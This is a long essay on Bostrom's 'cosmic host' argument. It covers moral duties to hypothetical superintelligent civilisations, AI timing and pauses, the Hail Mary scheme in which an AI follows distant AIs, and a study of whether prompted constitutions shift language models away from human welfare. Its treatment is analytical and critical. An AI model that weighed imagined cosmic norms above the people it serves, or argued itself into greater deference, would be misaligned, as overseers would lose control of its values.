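In his comment on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Wei Dai adds that the civilisation he describes, of agents under one superintelligence, might have taken over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of war. It might well think that stealing is good, because waiting for permission to use someone's resources often wastes them. If such civilisations dominated the cosmos, the constitutive ground might seem to imply that they could rightly take our resources.

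Bostrom's 2022 draft contains two possible answers. The first is that morality may have a function, roughly to help social life run more smoothly, and a rule that doesn't come close to serving it may not be a moral rule at all. This excludes norms that would wreck any society, but it doesn't clearly exclude a norm that lets the strong take from the weak, because such a norm might keep the peace among the strong.

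The second answer is that "wrong" might always refer, in our language, to what our own norms pick out, just as "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O even when we tell a story about a planet whose rivers contain some other clear liquid. People raised with the norm "might makes right" could then say something true in their language with those words, but the same words would still be false in ours.

This answer means we have no moral obligation to follow a cruel host's norms, but it also weakens the case for following a kind host's. If human practice fixes what "wrong" means, the host's norms cannot change what is wrong, however admirable they are. Bostrom needs our moral words to refer, at least in part, to the norms of the widest community. If they do, we can't assume that those words would keep their familiar meaning if that community turned out to be cruel.

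He also points out that norms can protect the weak even when the powerful have the most say. One elite faction may offer the wider population protection in return for support against a rival, or powerful altruists may use their influence on behalf of others. Both could happen among civilisations, though the first requires the weak to be able to give useful support.

### Passengers, guests and immigrants

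The derivative ground requires only that we have ordinary duties to other people. Bostrom gives three examples. A passenger in a shared sleeping compartment may have moral reason to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if she is strong enough to get her way. A visitor may have reason to follow house rules that seem odd or misguided. A new immigrant may have reason to obey a mildly harmful law that she had no part in making, even if nobody would catch her breaking it.

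The immigrant's duty is the most disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), no theory of why people should obey the law is widely accepted, and philosophers such as A. John Simmons deny that most citizens have any general duty to obey even a reasonably just state. The main theories base a duty to obey on consent, benefits, membership, or duties that people have simply as moral agents. Some theorists connect this last group of duties with living close together. The table applies three of these considerations to Bostrom's examples and to two kinds of host.

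| | Passenger | Guest | Immigrant | Distant host | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Did we consent?** | Only to sharing | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| **Do we benefit?** | A little | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if it has left us alone | Yes, but we had no choice |
| **Are we present among those affected?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Arguably |

Of the usual grounds for political obligation, consent is the hardest to extend to a cosmic host. David Hume rejected the idea that people agree to obey a government merely by staying where they were born. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who does not accept the captain's authority by declining to jump into the sea. Staying in the cosmos is even weaker evidence of consent, because we were born in it and cannot leave. Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is not a contract, so it is also not enough that we would have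 agreed to the host's norms if asked.

A better argument appeals to benefits received. H. L. A. Hart held that people who gain from others' restraint under a set of shared rules owe them similar restraint. If expansionist civilisations agreed long ago to leave young inhabited planets alone, and Earth survived as a result, it would seem unfair for our successors to settle every planet they could reach.

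Robert Nozick objected to this kind of reasoning with a story about neighbours who set up a public entertainment system and assign everyone a day to run it. You have enjoyed some of the broadcasts but never agreed to take part, and he thinks you do not have to take your turn. George Klosko replies that entertainment is too trivial a benefit, and that fairness can require people to help provide an indispensable benefit even if they could not refuse it. Being left alone to evolve would surely count as indispensable. But we have no evidence that anyone chose to leave us alone, and distance alone may have protected us.

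Immanuel Kant thought that people who cannot avoid living side by side have a duty to accept common laws, whether or not they have agreed to them. Passengers sharing a train compartment are in a similar position, because an open window affects all of them. A distant host is more like someone a thousand miles away who dislikes the thought of closed windows on trains. Her wish might count for something, but much less than the passengers' wishes.

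The duty would become stronger if a superintelligence we built expanded until it met other civilisations, but it would bind those civilisations too. Thomas Christiano, who also bases the duty to obey the law on justice, argues that the law binds people only if it gives everyone an equal say. Bostrom's good cosmic citizen accepts whatever say the cosmic order allots it. If the order gave us no say, we would have no duty to obey it under Christiano's argument.

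On the membership view, belonging to a group can create duties, just as people have duties to families they didn't choose. But if membership were enough, an exploited underclass would have a duty to obey its exploiters. Defenders of the view usually answer that only relationships with some real value create duties. We have no relationship of any kind with most possible hosts, so this version of the view gives us no duty to follow their norms.

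A simulator is harder to classify. We might live in its house and depend on it for everything. But we would be more like children born in the house than guests who accepted an invitation, and a householder who brings a child into existence takes on duties too. Even a guest has no duty to follow a house rule that requires her to hurt another guest.

### When only prudential reasons remain

A host that merely imposes a rule on us is dominating us rather than upholding a norm with us. Thomas Hobbes thought that people who submit to a conqueror thereby consent to obey him. Few philosophers now accept that agreeing under threat of death creates a moral obligation, though the defeated plainly have a prudential reason to obey. If a host's rules reach us only as threats, we too have a prudential reason to obey, but our submission probably doesn't create a moral obligation.

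The same rule can be a norm for some parties and domination for others. In 1884 and 1885, European powers met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. They expected one another to keep these rules, but the Africans whose land was at stake were not represented. A cosmic host might similarly have real norms among its members and impose the results on everyone else. To tell whether its norms were more than domination for us, we would have to ask whether its members accepted comparable limits on how they treated us and whether our objections could ever change the rules.

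Superior power and knowledge alone do not make a host's norms morally binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about God, noting that having the standing to hold someone accountable means being entitled to do so, which is different from being able to do it effectively. If a dominating host forbade torture, we would have excellent moral reasons to comply, but we would have those reasons even without the prohibition.

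### Whether the host knows better

The epistemic ground does not require the host to have authority. Bostrom asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be better at finding moral truth than a typical member of the host, especially when the host's members know far more than we do about almost everything else.

Greater intelligence would help a superintelligence with parts of moral thinking, such as foreseeing consequences, noticing inconsistencies and understanding what other creatures experience. It is less clear that intelligence would lead it to the right moral starting points. If moral truths are like mathematical truths, a better reasoner should discover more of them. But if finding them takes something like sympathy, a superintelligence without it might miss them.

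The host's norms could also be a poor guide to what its members know about morality. In the 2022 draft, Bostrom suggests that psychopaths may predict other people's moral reactions more or less normally while lacking the motives that usually go with this ability. Likewise, a host might understand morality perfectly and still follow rules that merely suited the host.

Agreement among many civilisations is good evidence only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 10,001 civilisations judge a yes-or-no moral question independently, and each has a 51 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. With a 49 percent chance each, that falls to about 2 percent. Civilisations that joined the host by expanding might share a bias in favour of expansion, and even a large majority of them would then provide almost no evidence about whether expansion is right.

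Even if the host is very reliable, we have to guess what it thinks. Suppose it is right about 95 percent of moral questions and we are right about 70 percent, and that our guesses about its opinion are correct 70 percent of the time, whether or not the host is right. If we adopt those guesses as our opinions, we will be right 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68 percent of the time, slightly less often than if we had trusted our own judgment. Deferring helps only if our guesses are correct more than about 72 percent of the time. And if we guess by asking what seems right to us, we will only repeat our own opinions.

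A more promising way to defer is to wait. Bostrom suggests keeping resources available for moral purposes until the host can tell us what it thinks, or until we know nearly as much as it does. But he warns that cosmic norms may apply to what we do now, and that a better-informed humanity may lack the moral motives to follow them.

### Realists, anti-realists and contractualists

A moral realist, who thinks moral truth is independent of anyone's attitudes, would reject the constitutive ground. She could still treat the host as a moral expert whose views she does not yet know. If she learned that it approved of cruelty, she would have to decide whether to doubt her own view or the host's expertise. She might reasonably be more confident that torturing people for fun is wrong than that any unfamiliar mind is a moral expert.

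An anti-realist denies that there are independent moral truths, so on her view the host cannot be a moral expert. Whether its wishes matter depends on what she already cares about, and many people do care about respecting others' wishes. Bostrom's theory in *Base Camp* falls between realism and anti-realism, and he says it counts as realism on some definitions but not on others. Someone who accepts the theory has the strongest reason to take the constitutive ground seriously.

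A contractualist holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She would not accept the host's norms just because its members agreed on them, since newcomers and the weak might have reasonable objections. She might accept a rule against destroying what others depend on, and reject one that gave the weak nothing. *Base Camp* is similar to her approach, but its norms are always open to renegotiation, and the parties can include institutions and AI systems as well as people.

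### Humility and loyalty to human values

Bostrom compares people who insist that human norms must prevail at any cost to someone so sure of his own convictions that he violates his society's rules. He thinks the human attitude might be worse, given how far below the host we stand. Our moral history gives us reason for humility even if the host is not superior to us. People confident in their morality have defended slavery and burned heretics, and it would be surprising if our generation were the first to make no comparable mistake. A superintelligence could make our mistakes permanent across a vast region. If a modest share of that region would satisfy most of what humans want, we could leave a great deal undecided without giving up much.

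Those who would keep human values can reply that a value is not a guess about what wiser beings would say. A mother's love for her son does not depend on whether a superintelligence would find him lovable. If advanced minds saw no value in friendship or grief, this might show only that they were different from us. Humans may also be the only ones who will look after what humans love. People willing to abandon any value because a superior being told them to would have no defence against a cruel host, or against other humans who claimed to speak for it.

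These positions conflict less than they seem to, because much of the case for humility concerns what we impose on others, while the case for loyalty is strongest for what we agree to do ourselves. Martin Luther similarly held that Christians under hostile rulers must disobey commands contrary to God's but must not actively resist. That is too much patience to expect of people under a tyrant. But a civilisation that may be weak and badly informed could reasonably start by refusing to take part in cruelty, whoever demands it, without claiming a right to arrange the rest of the cosmos.

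## Choosing a policy, including for AI

Someone who thinks a cosmic host may exist, and that its norms may give her reasons to act, still has to choose a policy. She could ignore the host, comply with its likely norms where that requires little of her, leave the question to wiser successors, or try to build the norms into AI now. She can combine some of these policies, but each can fail, and some failures would be hard to notice.

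### Ignoring the host, or complying where it is cheap

A person who ignores the host avoids a lot of guesswork. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the chance of a host with discoverable norms that concern us is only about 3 percent, and possible hosts with opposite wishes further weaken the case for following one. If she keeps her promises and avoids cruelty for ordinary reasons, she will also do much of what a decent host would want.

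Ignoring the host is riskier when ordinary decency does not settle a question and the act is irreversible, as with the drill on the icy moon or a decision about how to use whole galaxies. An agent might never discover its mistake, because a distant host would not tell it that favour had been withheld, and a simulator could end the simulation. The best safeguard is to decide in advance what evidence would reopen the question, such as the discovery of life that arose independently of Earth's.

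A modest belief in the host is enough to justify following a norm that requires little sacrifice. If following it loses us 1 unit of value and 100 units are at stake, hosts that reward it must be more than one percentage point likelier than hosts that punish it. Sterilising the drill could plausibly meet that condition. Leaving half of all reachable galaxies empty would require a far larger margin or far larger stakes, and simply imagining larger stakes leads back to the problem of Pascal's mugging.

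The demands of this policy can add up, since twenty norms that each take half a percent of our resources together take a tenth of them. The policy can also make little difference, because decent people already follow most norms that demand little. Someone could detect either problem by recording every decision she made differently because of the host and the resources it took. But the record would not help if the host cared little about small courtesies and a great deal about what kind of superintelligence we build.

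### Leaving the question to successors

Bostrom thinks the host may care much more about what a later and more powerful humanity does than about what we do now. If so, the host might be content for us to put off most decisions until we know more. But this depends on our successors being disposed to follow cosmic norms, and he gives two reasons to doubt that they would be.

Our successors may lack the moral motive to follow the host's norms. Greater knowledge should make robust prudential reasons more effective, but it does not supply a moral motive. A civilisation might spend a century learning about the host while competition eliminates everyone who gives anything away. It could then know the norms very well and have no inclination to act on them. Our decisions now might therefore matter to the host because they affect what sort of successors we have.

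The other reason is that some prudential considerations apply only while an agent doesn't know its own position. Suppose a civilisation has an even chance of turning out strong or weak, and a norm requires the strong to give up 10 units so that the weak gain 30. Before the civilisation learns its position, the norm is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = +10 to it. Once it learns that it is strong, the norm is worth −10. Philosophers say that people who choose rules without knowing their place in society are behind a veil of ignorance. Bostrom suggests that a moral being might prefer us to make some choices while we are still behind such a veil, because the self-interest of imperfectly moral agents is then closer to what morality requires.

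This is a reason to bind our successors before they find out how strong they are. But commitment races show the risk of agents binding themselves while they know too little to choose well. A promise to share with the weak on terms that others in our position would also accept seems fairly safe, unlike a promise to insist on a particular share. Lukas Finnveden, who has written about the practical side of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), is inclined to leave most such questions to the future, but worries that people could make unwise commitments or learn too much too early. He suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent.

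If deferral failed because our successors lacked the motive, they would probably have clever justifications for whatever they did, and nobody would be left to object, so it would be better to look for signs beforehand. Successors who keep inconvenient promises to animals, weaker AI systems or people without power are more likely to respect a host that cannot reach them. It would be a bad sign if options we meant to keep open kept closing.

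### Why a host might want superintelligence

Building the norms into AI would have the largest consequences of the four policies. Bostrom starts from the premise that a host has little influence over a region it cannot reach. Humans mostly lack the motive to follow cosmic norms, do not know what the norms require, and have almost no power beyond the crust of one planet. A superintelligence would probably understand the norms better and could act on them across a much larger region. A host that cares what happens here may therefore want us to build one.

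Whether a cosmic host wants us to build superintelligence depends on which kind it expects us to build. Bostrom thinks that almost any host would welcome a superintelligence aligned with that host. A less devoted but cooperative one might still be welcome as a trading partner that helps uphold the cosmic order, while a quarrelsome one might be worse than none. Suppose these are worth 100, 40 and −60 to the host, compared with no superintelligence. If their probabilities are 10, 50 and 40 percent, building superintelligence is worth 10 + 20 − 24 = +6 to the host. If the last two probabilities are 40 and 50 percent instead, it is worth 10 + 16 − 30 = −4. So the host would want us to build superintelligence only if we are reasonably good at building it.

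The argument also assumes that the host has no direct access to our region. A simulator does have access, so it would not need us to build anything for it, though it might be curious about what we would build. An expansionist civilisation on its way here might prefer the territory to be empty when it arrives.

### Delays and pauses

Bostrom considers three ways the timing of superintelligence could matter to a host: the passage of time itself, the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, and the character of whatever people build.

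He tentatively treats the passage of time as comparatively unimportant because a century is negligible on an astronomical scale. Time would matter more to a host that cares about individuals alive now, because about 60 million people die each year. It might also matter to a host that cares about digital minds. If their number doubles roughly every year, a one-year pause just before superintelligence could more than double the total time that such minds live before it arrives. Delaying superintelligence could also affect how much computing power a simulation uses. It may save the simulator computing power if the simulation stops in a fixed year, but use more if the simulation stops when superintelligence arrives.

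The chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence seems more important to Bostrom. He thinks most delays would raise it, because each extra year leaves time for human extinction or permanent stagnation, though a delay might not raise it if the alternative is a race that could end in a war that destroys everyone. He expects the risks of extinction and stagnation to rise as weapons improve and as AI gives rulers better tools for censorship and detecting dissent. He adds that a civilisation may not notice when it becomes stuck, just as a supertanker keeps moving long after its engine fails. If the combined risk were 0.2 percent a year, a five-year delay would add about 1 percent and a fifty-year delay about 9.5 percent.

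The kind of delay matters as well as its length. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses:

- **A voluntary pause.** A developer about a year ahead of its nearest competitor works out how to build superintelligence. It waits six months to double-check its safety mechanisms.
- **A global moratorium.** Shortly before superintelligence becomes possible, campaigners against AI persuade world leaders to ban everyone from running advanced AI models for six months.

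He thinks the moratorium would be more likely than the voluntary pause to result in nobody ever building superintelligence. The voluntary pause can't last indefinitely, because competitors will eventually catch up. During a moratorium, public opinion may harden, and the agencies that enforce the ban may gain power and reasons to extend it.

That seems right but incomplete, because competition may end a voluntary pause before the developer has finished checking, and a competitor that catches up may not check at all. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, a moratorium would raise this to 13 percent, and any superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of turning out well. If a bad superintelligence is no worse for the host than none, the moratorium is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good outcome from 60 percent to more than about 62 percent.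 If a bad one does as much harm as a good one does good, anything above about 60.3 percent is enough. A host that fears conflict with a bad superintelligence could therefore favour a moratorium that improved safety only slightly.

Bostrom is much less sure how timing would affect the character of a superintelligence. More time might let researchers solve the alignment problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend. But computing hardware would also accumulate, so the first superintelligence might gain power more explosively and be harder to align. It is also unclear whether a host would prefer an AI aligned with humans. If misaligned AI systems nearly all end up with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of such systems, it might prefer our attempt at alignment to fail. If they end up with several competing goals that all demand vast resources, it might prefer us to succeed.

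Two years later, Bostrom (2026) returned to the question of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* but left the host out. He considers only the interests of people already alive and sets aside simulations, aliens, theology, trade between superintelligences and noncausal decision theories. He still calls these matters relevant and important, so the paper does not revise his argument about the host.

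Its simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching superintelligence immediately then raises their life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* can be as high as 97 percent. In models that allow for safety research, the best plan is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the actual system. Bostrom also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

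This advice resembles the leading developer's voluntary pause, but the reasons differ. In the 2026 paper, long delays are bad because about 170,000 people die every day. The earlier draft gives those deaths little weight from the host's point of view. A host might also find the 97 percent threshold appalling, since the calculation ignores what a superintelligence would do after killing everyone. In a foreword to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that an overall judgement about timing would have to include other important factors. He also told a critic on the forum that he would not argue that the paper's perspective is the correct one.

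### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Bostrom thinks a host may care more about whether an AI is cooperative than about its exact goal. But how cooperative an AI is depends partly on whether its goal is resource-satiable, meaning that a modest amount of resources largely fulfils it. Human goals seem to be resource-satiable, which is why humans prefer one certain galaxy to a 1 percent chance of a hundred. An agent that values every galaxy equally would be indifferent, because both options provide one galaxy on average.

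An agent with a satiable goal is easy to bargain with. Suppose its utility from *g* galaxies is *g*/(*g* + 0.01), which comes to 0.990 for one galaxy and 0.9999 for a hundred. It would trade a 98 percent chance of keeping a hundred galaxies for a 99 percent chance of keeping one. An agent that values every galaxy equally would give up only about one of the hundred to raise its chance from 98 to 99 percent. The host's members could therefore make peace with the satiable agent and keep nearly everything.

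Bostrom thinks it might be technically easier to give a superintelligence a highly satiable goal than to align it fully with what humans want. Developers who could not achieve full alignment might then at least avoid building an AI that threatens the rest of the cosmos. But an AI that gets along with the host could still be disastrous for humanity. An AI that wants only one galaxy of paperclips might begin with the Earth, and it might seize other galaxies to guard that one. A satiable goal makes agreement easier but does not replace a disposition to cooperate, and humans have further requirements that a host may not share.

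### An AI that follows distant AIs

Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, proposed a more direct way to give distant minds a say. He feared that nobody would manage in time to program an AI with what humanity would want on reflection. As a last resort, he suggested making the AI follow the lead of AIs that it expects to exist elsewhere, in the hope that some have values close to ours. In that proposal, distant AIs were a means of preserving human values, whereas the 2024 draft gives their norms weight in their own right.

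In an early version of the proposal, our AI copies the structures that it believes alien AIs build. Since it could not know these exactly, it would have to judge which approximations are close enough. Humans think a large person resembles a small person more than a cylinder of the same size, but that is hard to program. In another version, the AI imagines asking alien AIs for instructions and follows the ones it predicts. The version that Bostrom develops furthest relies on acausal trade:

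1. The designers make our AI want other AIs to build a "cookie", some small and cheap object such as a particular data file.
2. Our AI cannot build cookies in distant regions, but the AIs there can do so for almost nothing.
3. Those AIs work out what our AI wants, and build cookies in return for some influence over what it does.
4. Any of them that care about people like us use their influence to help humans here.

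Another superintelligence must be able to guess the recipe, but a civilisation like ours should be unlikely to guess it, because such a civilisation could not deliver its side of the bargain. The superintelligence's guess need not be exact, since it could build a septillion different candidates with little effort.

Bostrom gives the cookies a small weight by multiplying the value of the AI's main goal by 1 + 0.1*U*, where *U* is the fraction of alien AIs that build one. Suppose the AI controls 100 billion galaxies, but its makers got the main goal wrong and it cares about paperclips. Persuading 1 percent of alien AIs to build cookies would raise the multiplier by 0.001, so the AI would give up about 100 million galaxies to do it. If the alien AIs capture 1 percent of this gain, 1 percent of them have human-friendly values, and those values have 1 percent of the influence within that group,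 humans get 100 galaxies. Bostrom gets a thousand because he starts from a billion galaxies instead of the 100 million his formula gives. Either outcome would be far better for humans than a universe of paperclips.

The scheme could also reward bad behaviour. If *U* were the fraction of all superintelligences that build cookies, an alien AI could gain influence by copying itself, so Bostrom would count only AIs that arose independently. Our AI might also refuse to give anything in return because someone else's trade will probably produce its favourite cookie anyway, so he would count only cookies that others build specifically to trade with our AI. Neither change helps if distant AIs do not trade acausally, or if few of them care about creatures like us. Nobody on Earth could check whether any cookies exist, so if the scheme failed, the only sign might be an AI giving away resources based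 on predictions that no one else could test.

### A small weight, and modest conclusions

A fixed weight would not reflect what we learn. The March 2026 essay that set out Bostrom's premises as a ladder suggests giving cosmic norms a small weight beside other values and raising it as we become more confident that the norms exist and what they contain. Suppose the weight equals the probability that such norms exist and we have identified them correctly, starting at 3 percent. Evidence that is five times as likely if both are true as if either is false would raise the weight to about 13 percent. Finding alien microbes would be weaker evidence, because it would tell us little about what advanced civilisations want.

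Letting an AI give the host's norms more weight as evidence accumulates is safer than building in today's guesses about them, which a superintelligence might pursue rigidly instead of correcting. But the weight must also be able to fall, and someone other than the AI must help judge the evidence. Otherwise an AI that already favoured the norms could argue itself into giving them more weight. If the weight kept rising after clever arguments but never after observations, that would suggest the method was failing.

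Finnveden's conclusions from ECL are modest too. They apply only to people who care about what happens in places they can never reach. Some of these people, for example, mainly want to create good lives, while others mainly want to prevent suffering. Finnveden guesses that a person's choice provides at least a tenth as much evidence about what people with different values choose as about what people with the same values choose. If so, each group should give the other's values at least a tenth of the weight it gives its own. He also considers a hypothetical case where ten times as many distant agents share our view of suffering as share our idea of a good future, but our choices are only half as strongly correlated with those of the first group as with those of the second. Reducing suffering would then become five times as valuable.

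Finnveden points out that if humans went extinct, aliens would eventually use some of the space we would have settled. ECL therefore makes preventing extinction from causes other than AI slightly less urgent, though he thinks it unlikely to lose half its importance. If the host can reach our region, the same point weakens Bostrom's argument about delay, because superintelligence from elsewhere might take the place of one we never built. Finnveden sees more promise in making AI systems inclined to look for agreements that benefit everyone, even if the systems turn out to be misaligned. He estimates that ECL could make work on how misaligned AI treats alien civilisations 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. Developers can try to make AI cooperative in this way without knowing what any host wants.

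### Who speaks for the host

A developer who already wants to build superintelligence quickly could claim that a cosmic host wants it too, and his opponents could just as easily claim that the host wants a ban. This is a serious risk with any authority that cannot speak for itself. But the idea of a host also has implications that most developers would not like, such as giving up a large share of the resources their machines might control. People can test their sincerity by writing down what they think a host would want before they consider what suits them, and then checking whether the list contains anything they would rather not do.

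A related objection is that talk of a host hides political questions. The people who will live with the results should decide how fast to build superintelligence, who should control it and what risks to accept. If experts present the answers as deductions about distant civilisations, few citizens can argue with them. This objection also appeared in some language models' responses in conversations about Bostrom's draft. Defenders can reply that the host may be relevant to these decisions without determining who makes them, and that legislators already weigh technical arguments that most voters cannot follow. That reply works only if the host remains one consideration among many in an open debate. Choosing how much weight an AI should give to cosmic norms is also a political decision, even if it looks like a technical setting.

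The most serious worry is that belief in a host could be used to justify harming people now. Suppose someone believes that sacrificing 10 lives has a 3 percent chance of pleasing a host that would then save 1,000 lives elsewhere. She expects 30 lives saved for 10 lost, and she can always strengthen the case by imagining a more generous host. Defenders can answer that a host worth respecting would probably forbid such sacrifices, but someone who trusts her arithmetic may not be persuaded by an answer that is only probable. A firmer safeguard is a rule that guesses about a host never justify harming people who have not agreed to it. Anyone who adopts this rule must accept that she might one day break a norm that a host really holds.

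## Testing whether AI models reason this way

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to work out a host's norms better than humans can. Nobody can test that yet, but researchers can check whether today's language models act on the idea of a host when a prompt supplies it. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a project by the researcher who reconstructed Bostrom's premises as a ladder, tested this and published its main results in March 2026.

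### Six delegates and thirty scenarios

An AI model's constitution is a written statement of the principles it should follow. The project started from a 37-clause constitution based on public descriptions of the one the AI company Anthropic used in 2022 and 2023. Language models then played six delegates, each of whom proposed changes to every clause. Five represented Kantian ethics, consequentialism, contractualism, virtue ethics and the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. Finally, a model merged the amendments into one document, once assuming a 10 percent credence in a host and once assuming 90 percent.

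The project also describes these percentages as the host delegate's share of the vote. But someone could be 90 percent sure that a host exists and still give its norms only 10 percent of the vote. The two constitutions therefore mix belief in a host with deference to it, and a model that responds to either constitution could be responding to the belief or to the deference.

The researcher put each constitution into the prompts of about a dozen models, without retraining them, and gave them 30 scenarios. Language models had written the scenarios too, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and Indigenous myth. In each scenario, a model picked its first and last choice among three options: one for human welfare, one for reducing suffering and one for the host's norms. Most models went through the set three times, giving 90 answers each per constitution.

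### How far the prompts moved the models

Among the leading commercial models, Google's Gemini models moved the most, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash moved further than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro put the host's option first in 18 percent of its answers without a constitution and in 35 percent under the 90 percent constitution. It rarely put that option in the middle, and under the 90 percent constitution it still ranked it last in 53 percent of its answers, down from 66 percent.

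The 10 percent constitution had the opposite effect. The share of Gemini 3 Pro's first choices that went to the host fell by 15 points, to about 3 percent, and the share of its last choices that did rose by 33 points, to nearly all of them. A model weighing expected value should care less about a host after learning that the chance of one is 10 percent only if it had previously assumed a higher chance. The model probably treated the low figure, or the other principles in the document, as a reason to dismiss the host altogether. This complicates the proposal to give cosmic norms a small weight that grows with the evidence, because a model prompted to give them a small weight may give them none.

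Anthropic's Claude models responded to the 90 percent constitution in three different ways. The table shows the change in first choices, in percentage points.

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | The host's norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare without the constitution. The constitution weakened that preference, but most of the answers went to reducing suffering. Opus 4.6's answers hardly changed. A difference of three percentage points is about three answers out of 90, or one scenario. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose to reduce suffering with or without a constitution, and GPT-5.1 chose the host slightly less often under the 90 percent version.

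The samples are too small for fine comparisons. If Gemini 3 Pro's 90 answers were independent, its 17-point rise would be about 2.6 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. But a model tends to repeat its answer when it sees the same scenario again. If the three runs always matched, there would be only 30 independent answers, and the rise would be about 1.5 standard errors. Comparing the same scenarios with and without the constitution removes some of this noise, so the effect on Gemini is probably real. The differences between the Claude models are less certain.

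Google retired Gemini 3 Pro that same month. Its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the host less often at baseline, and its rate rose by only 12 points under the 90 percent constitution. A few months of ordinary product development can evidently change how a model responds to the idea of a host, whether or not the developer intended it.

### The Empathy Engine

In one scenario, the Empathy Engine, the 90 percent constitution made several models *less* likely to choose the host's option. That option keeps an engine running for the sake of cosmic coordination, although trillions of simulated beings inside it suffer intensely. Models tended to choose it without a constitution, but Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro all switched to ending the suffering when given the 90 percent constitution.

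The constitution's wording seems to be the reason. Besides recommending cooperation, it gives *lexical* priority to preventing severe suffering, so no amount of any other good can outweigh it. The models that switched cited this priority and treated it as an absolute prohibition.

A version of the Chinese model Qwen3 that writes out its reasoning before answering gave a more interesting justification. It concluded that if similar agents across many possible worlds all adopted a policy of tolerating such suffering, they would lose the basis for coordinating with each other. The version that answers immediately kept the engine running. We would expect this difference if the extra reasoning let the model notice and resolve a conflict within the constitution, but the evidence is one scenario and a handful of runs.

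The reasoning version of Qwen3 had arguably inferred what a cooperative host would want, but the scoring counted its answer as a move away from the host. The scoring requires labeling in advance which option serves the host's norms, and here a language model had labeled keeping the engine running as that option. But priority to extreme suffering is one of the five minimal norms the same researcher had proposed for a cooperative host. In scenarios like this one, the score measures agreement with a language model's guess about the host. At least four of the 30 scenarios were especially sensitive to the rule about suffering, so the problem may also affect the totals.

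### Decision theory or cosmic scenery

A model might choose the host's option because it follows the argument for cooperation, or because the option matches the prompt's many references to aliens and simulations. To tell these apart, the researcher wrote another constitution, this one without cosmic content. It recommends choosing policies rather than single acts, keeping commitments, and asking what would happen if every agent in a similar position did the same. Its ideas come from updateless and functional decision theory, Immanuel Kant, and John Rawls's veil of ignorance.

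This decision-theory constitution shifted the Gemini models further toward the host than the 90 percent one did. Gemini 3 Pro's first choices for the host rose by 25 points, against 17 under the 90 percent constitution, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 26, against 12. Gemini 3 Flash's increase was 18 points larger than under the 90 percent constitution. Cosmic imagery in the prompt therefore can't fully explain the shifts, although the scenarios still contained plenty of it.

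The comparison is flawed because the decision-theory constitution also leaves out the rule about suffering and everything about human welfare. Removing support for two competing options could raise the share of answers favoring the host's option even if the model ignored the decision theory. A fairer control would be a constitution of the same length and structure with subtly scrambled content, so that it reads smoothly but recommends no coherent way of deciding. The researcher says this test could refute the claim, because if Gemini's answers shifted just as much under the scrambled text, Gemini was not responding to the reasoning.

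Another check used decision theory questions unrelated to hosts. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents do. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, the current version, DTBench, has 537 questions. Of these, 407 have correct answers, such as questions about what evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends in a given case, and random guessing scores 40 percent on them. The other 130 are about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would advise taking one box.

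The project used 81 of the attitude questions. If the constitution really made models reason about correlated choices, their answers here should have moved from causal decision theory (CDT) towards EDT. For the leading commercial models, they did:

| Model | Shift towards EDT under the 90 percent constitution |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 29 points |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 20 points |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 12 points |
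| **GPT-5.1** | 6 points |

The two Gemini models moved most on both tests, which fits the idea that they were following the argument. But Opus 4.5 moved towards EDT without moving much towards the host. These results are consistent, because someone can accept that correlation gives reasons to act and still doubt that a host exists, or think that cooperation with distant agents requires reducing suffering.

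The instruction-following version of OLMo 3.1, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, chose the host 7 points more often under the 90 percent constitution and 20 points more often under the decision-theory one, but it moved towards CDT on the Newcomb-like questions. The version that reasons at length mostly gave confused answers to those questions or none at all. OLMo probably picked up the tone of the constitutions without following their logic.

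A single question about attitudes can also mislead. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the documentation for a later Claude model, reproduces one about a woman who asks an assistant to check her machine-learning program. The assistant notices that the program will produce an AI agent that acts more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether it must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as a CDT answer. But a committed follower of EDT might also think the assistant has no obligation to mention it.

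The project has since added games to its questionnaires. One is a stag hunt, in which players gain most by cooperating but may get nothing if the others don't. The games are meant to test whether a constitution changes what a model does as well as what it says it would do. Another part of the project examines the internal activity of Qwen3-32B, a model small enough to study closely, as it processes 350 pairs of prompts that contrast EDT with CDT. The strongest evidence would be that artificially strengthening a pattern of activity that corresponds to evidential reasoning makes the model choose the host's option more often when its prompt doesn't mention hosts.

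### What later models do

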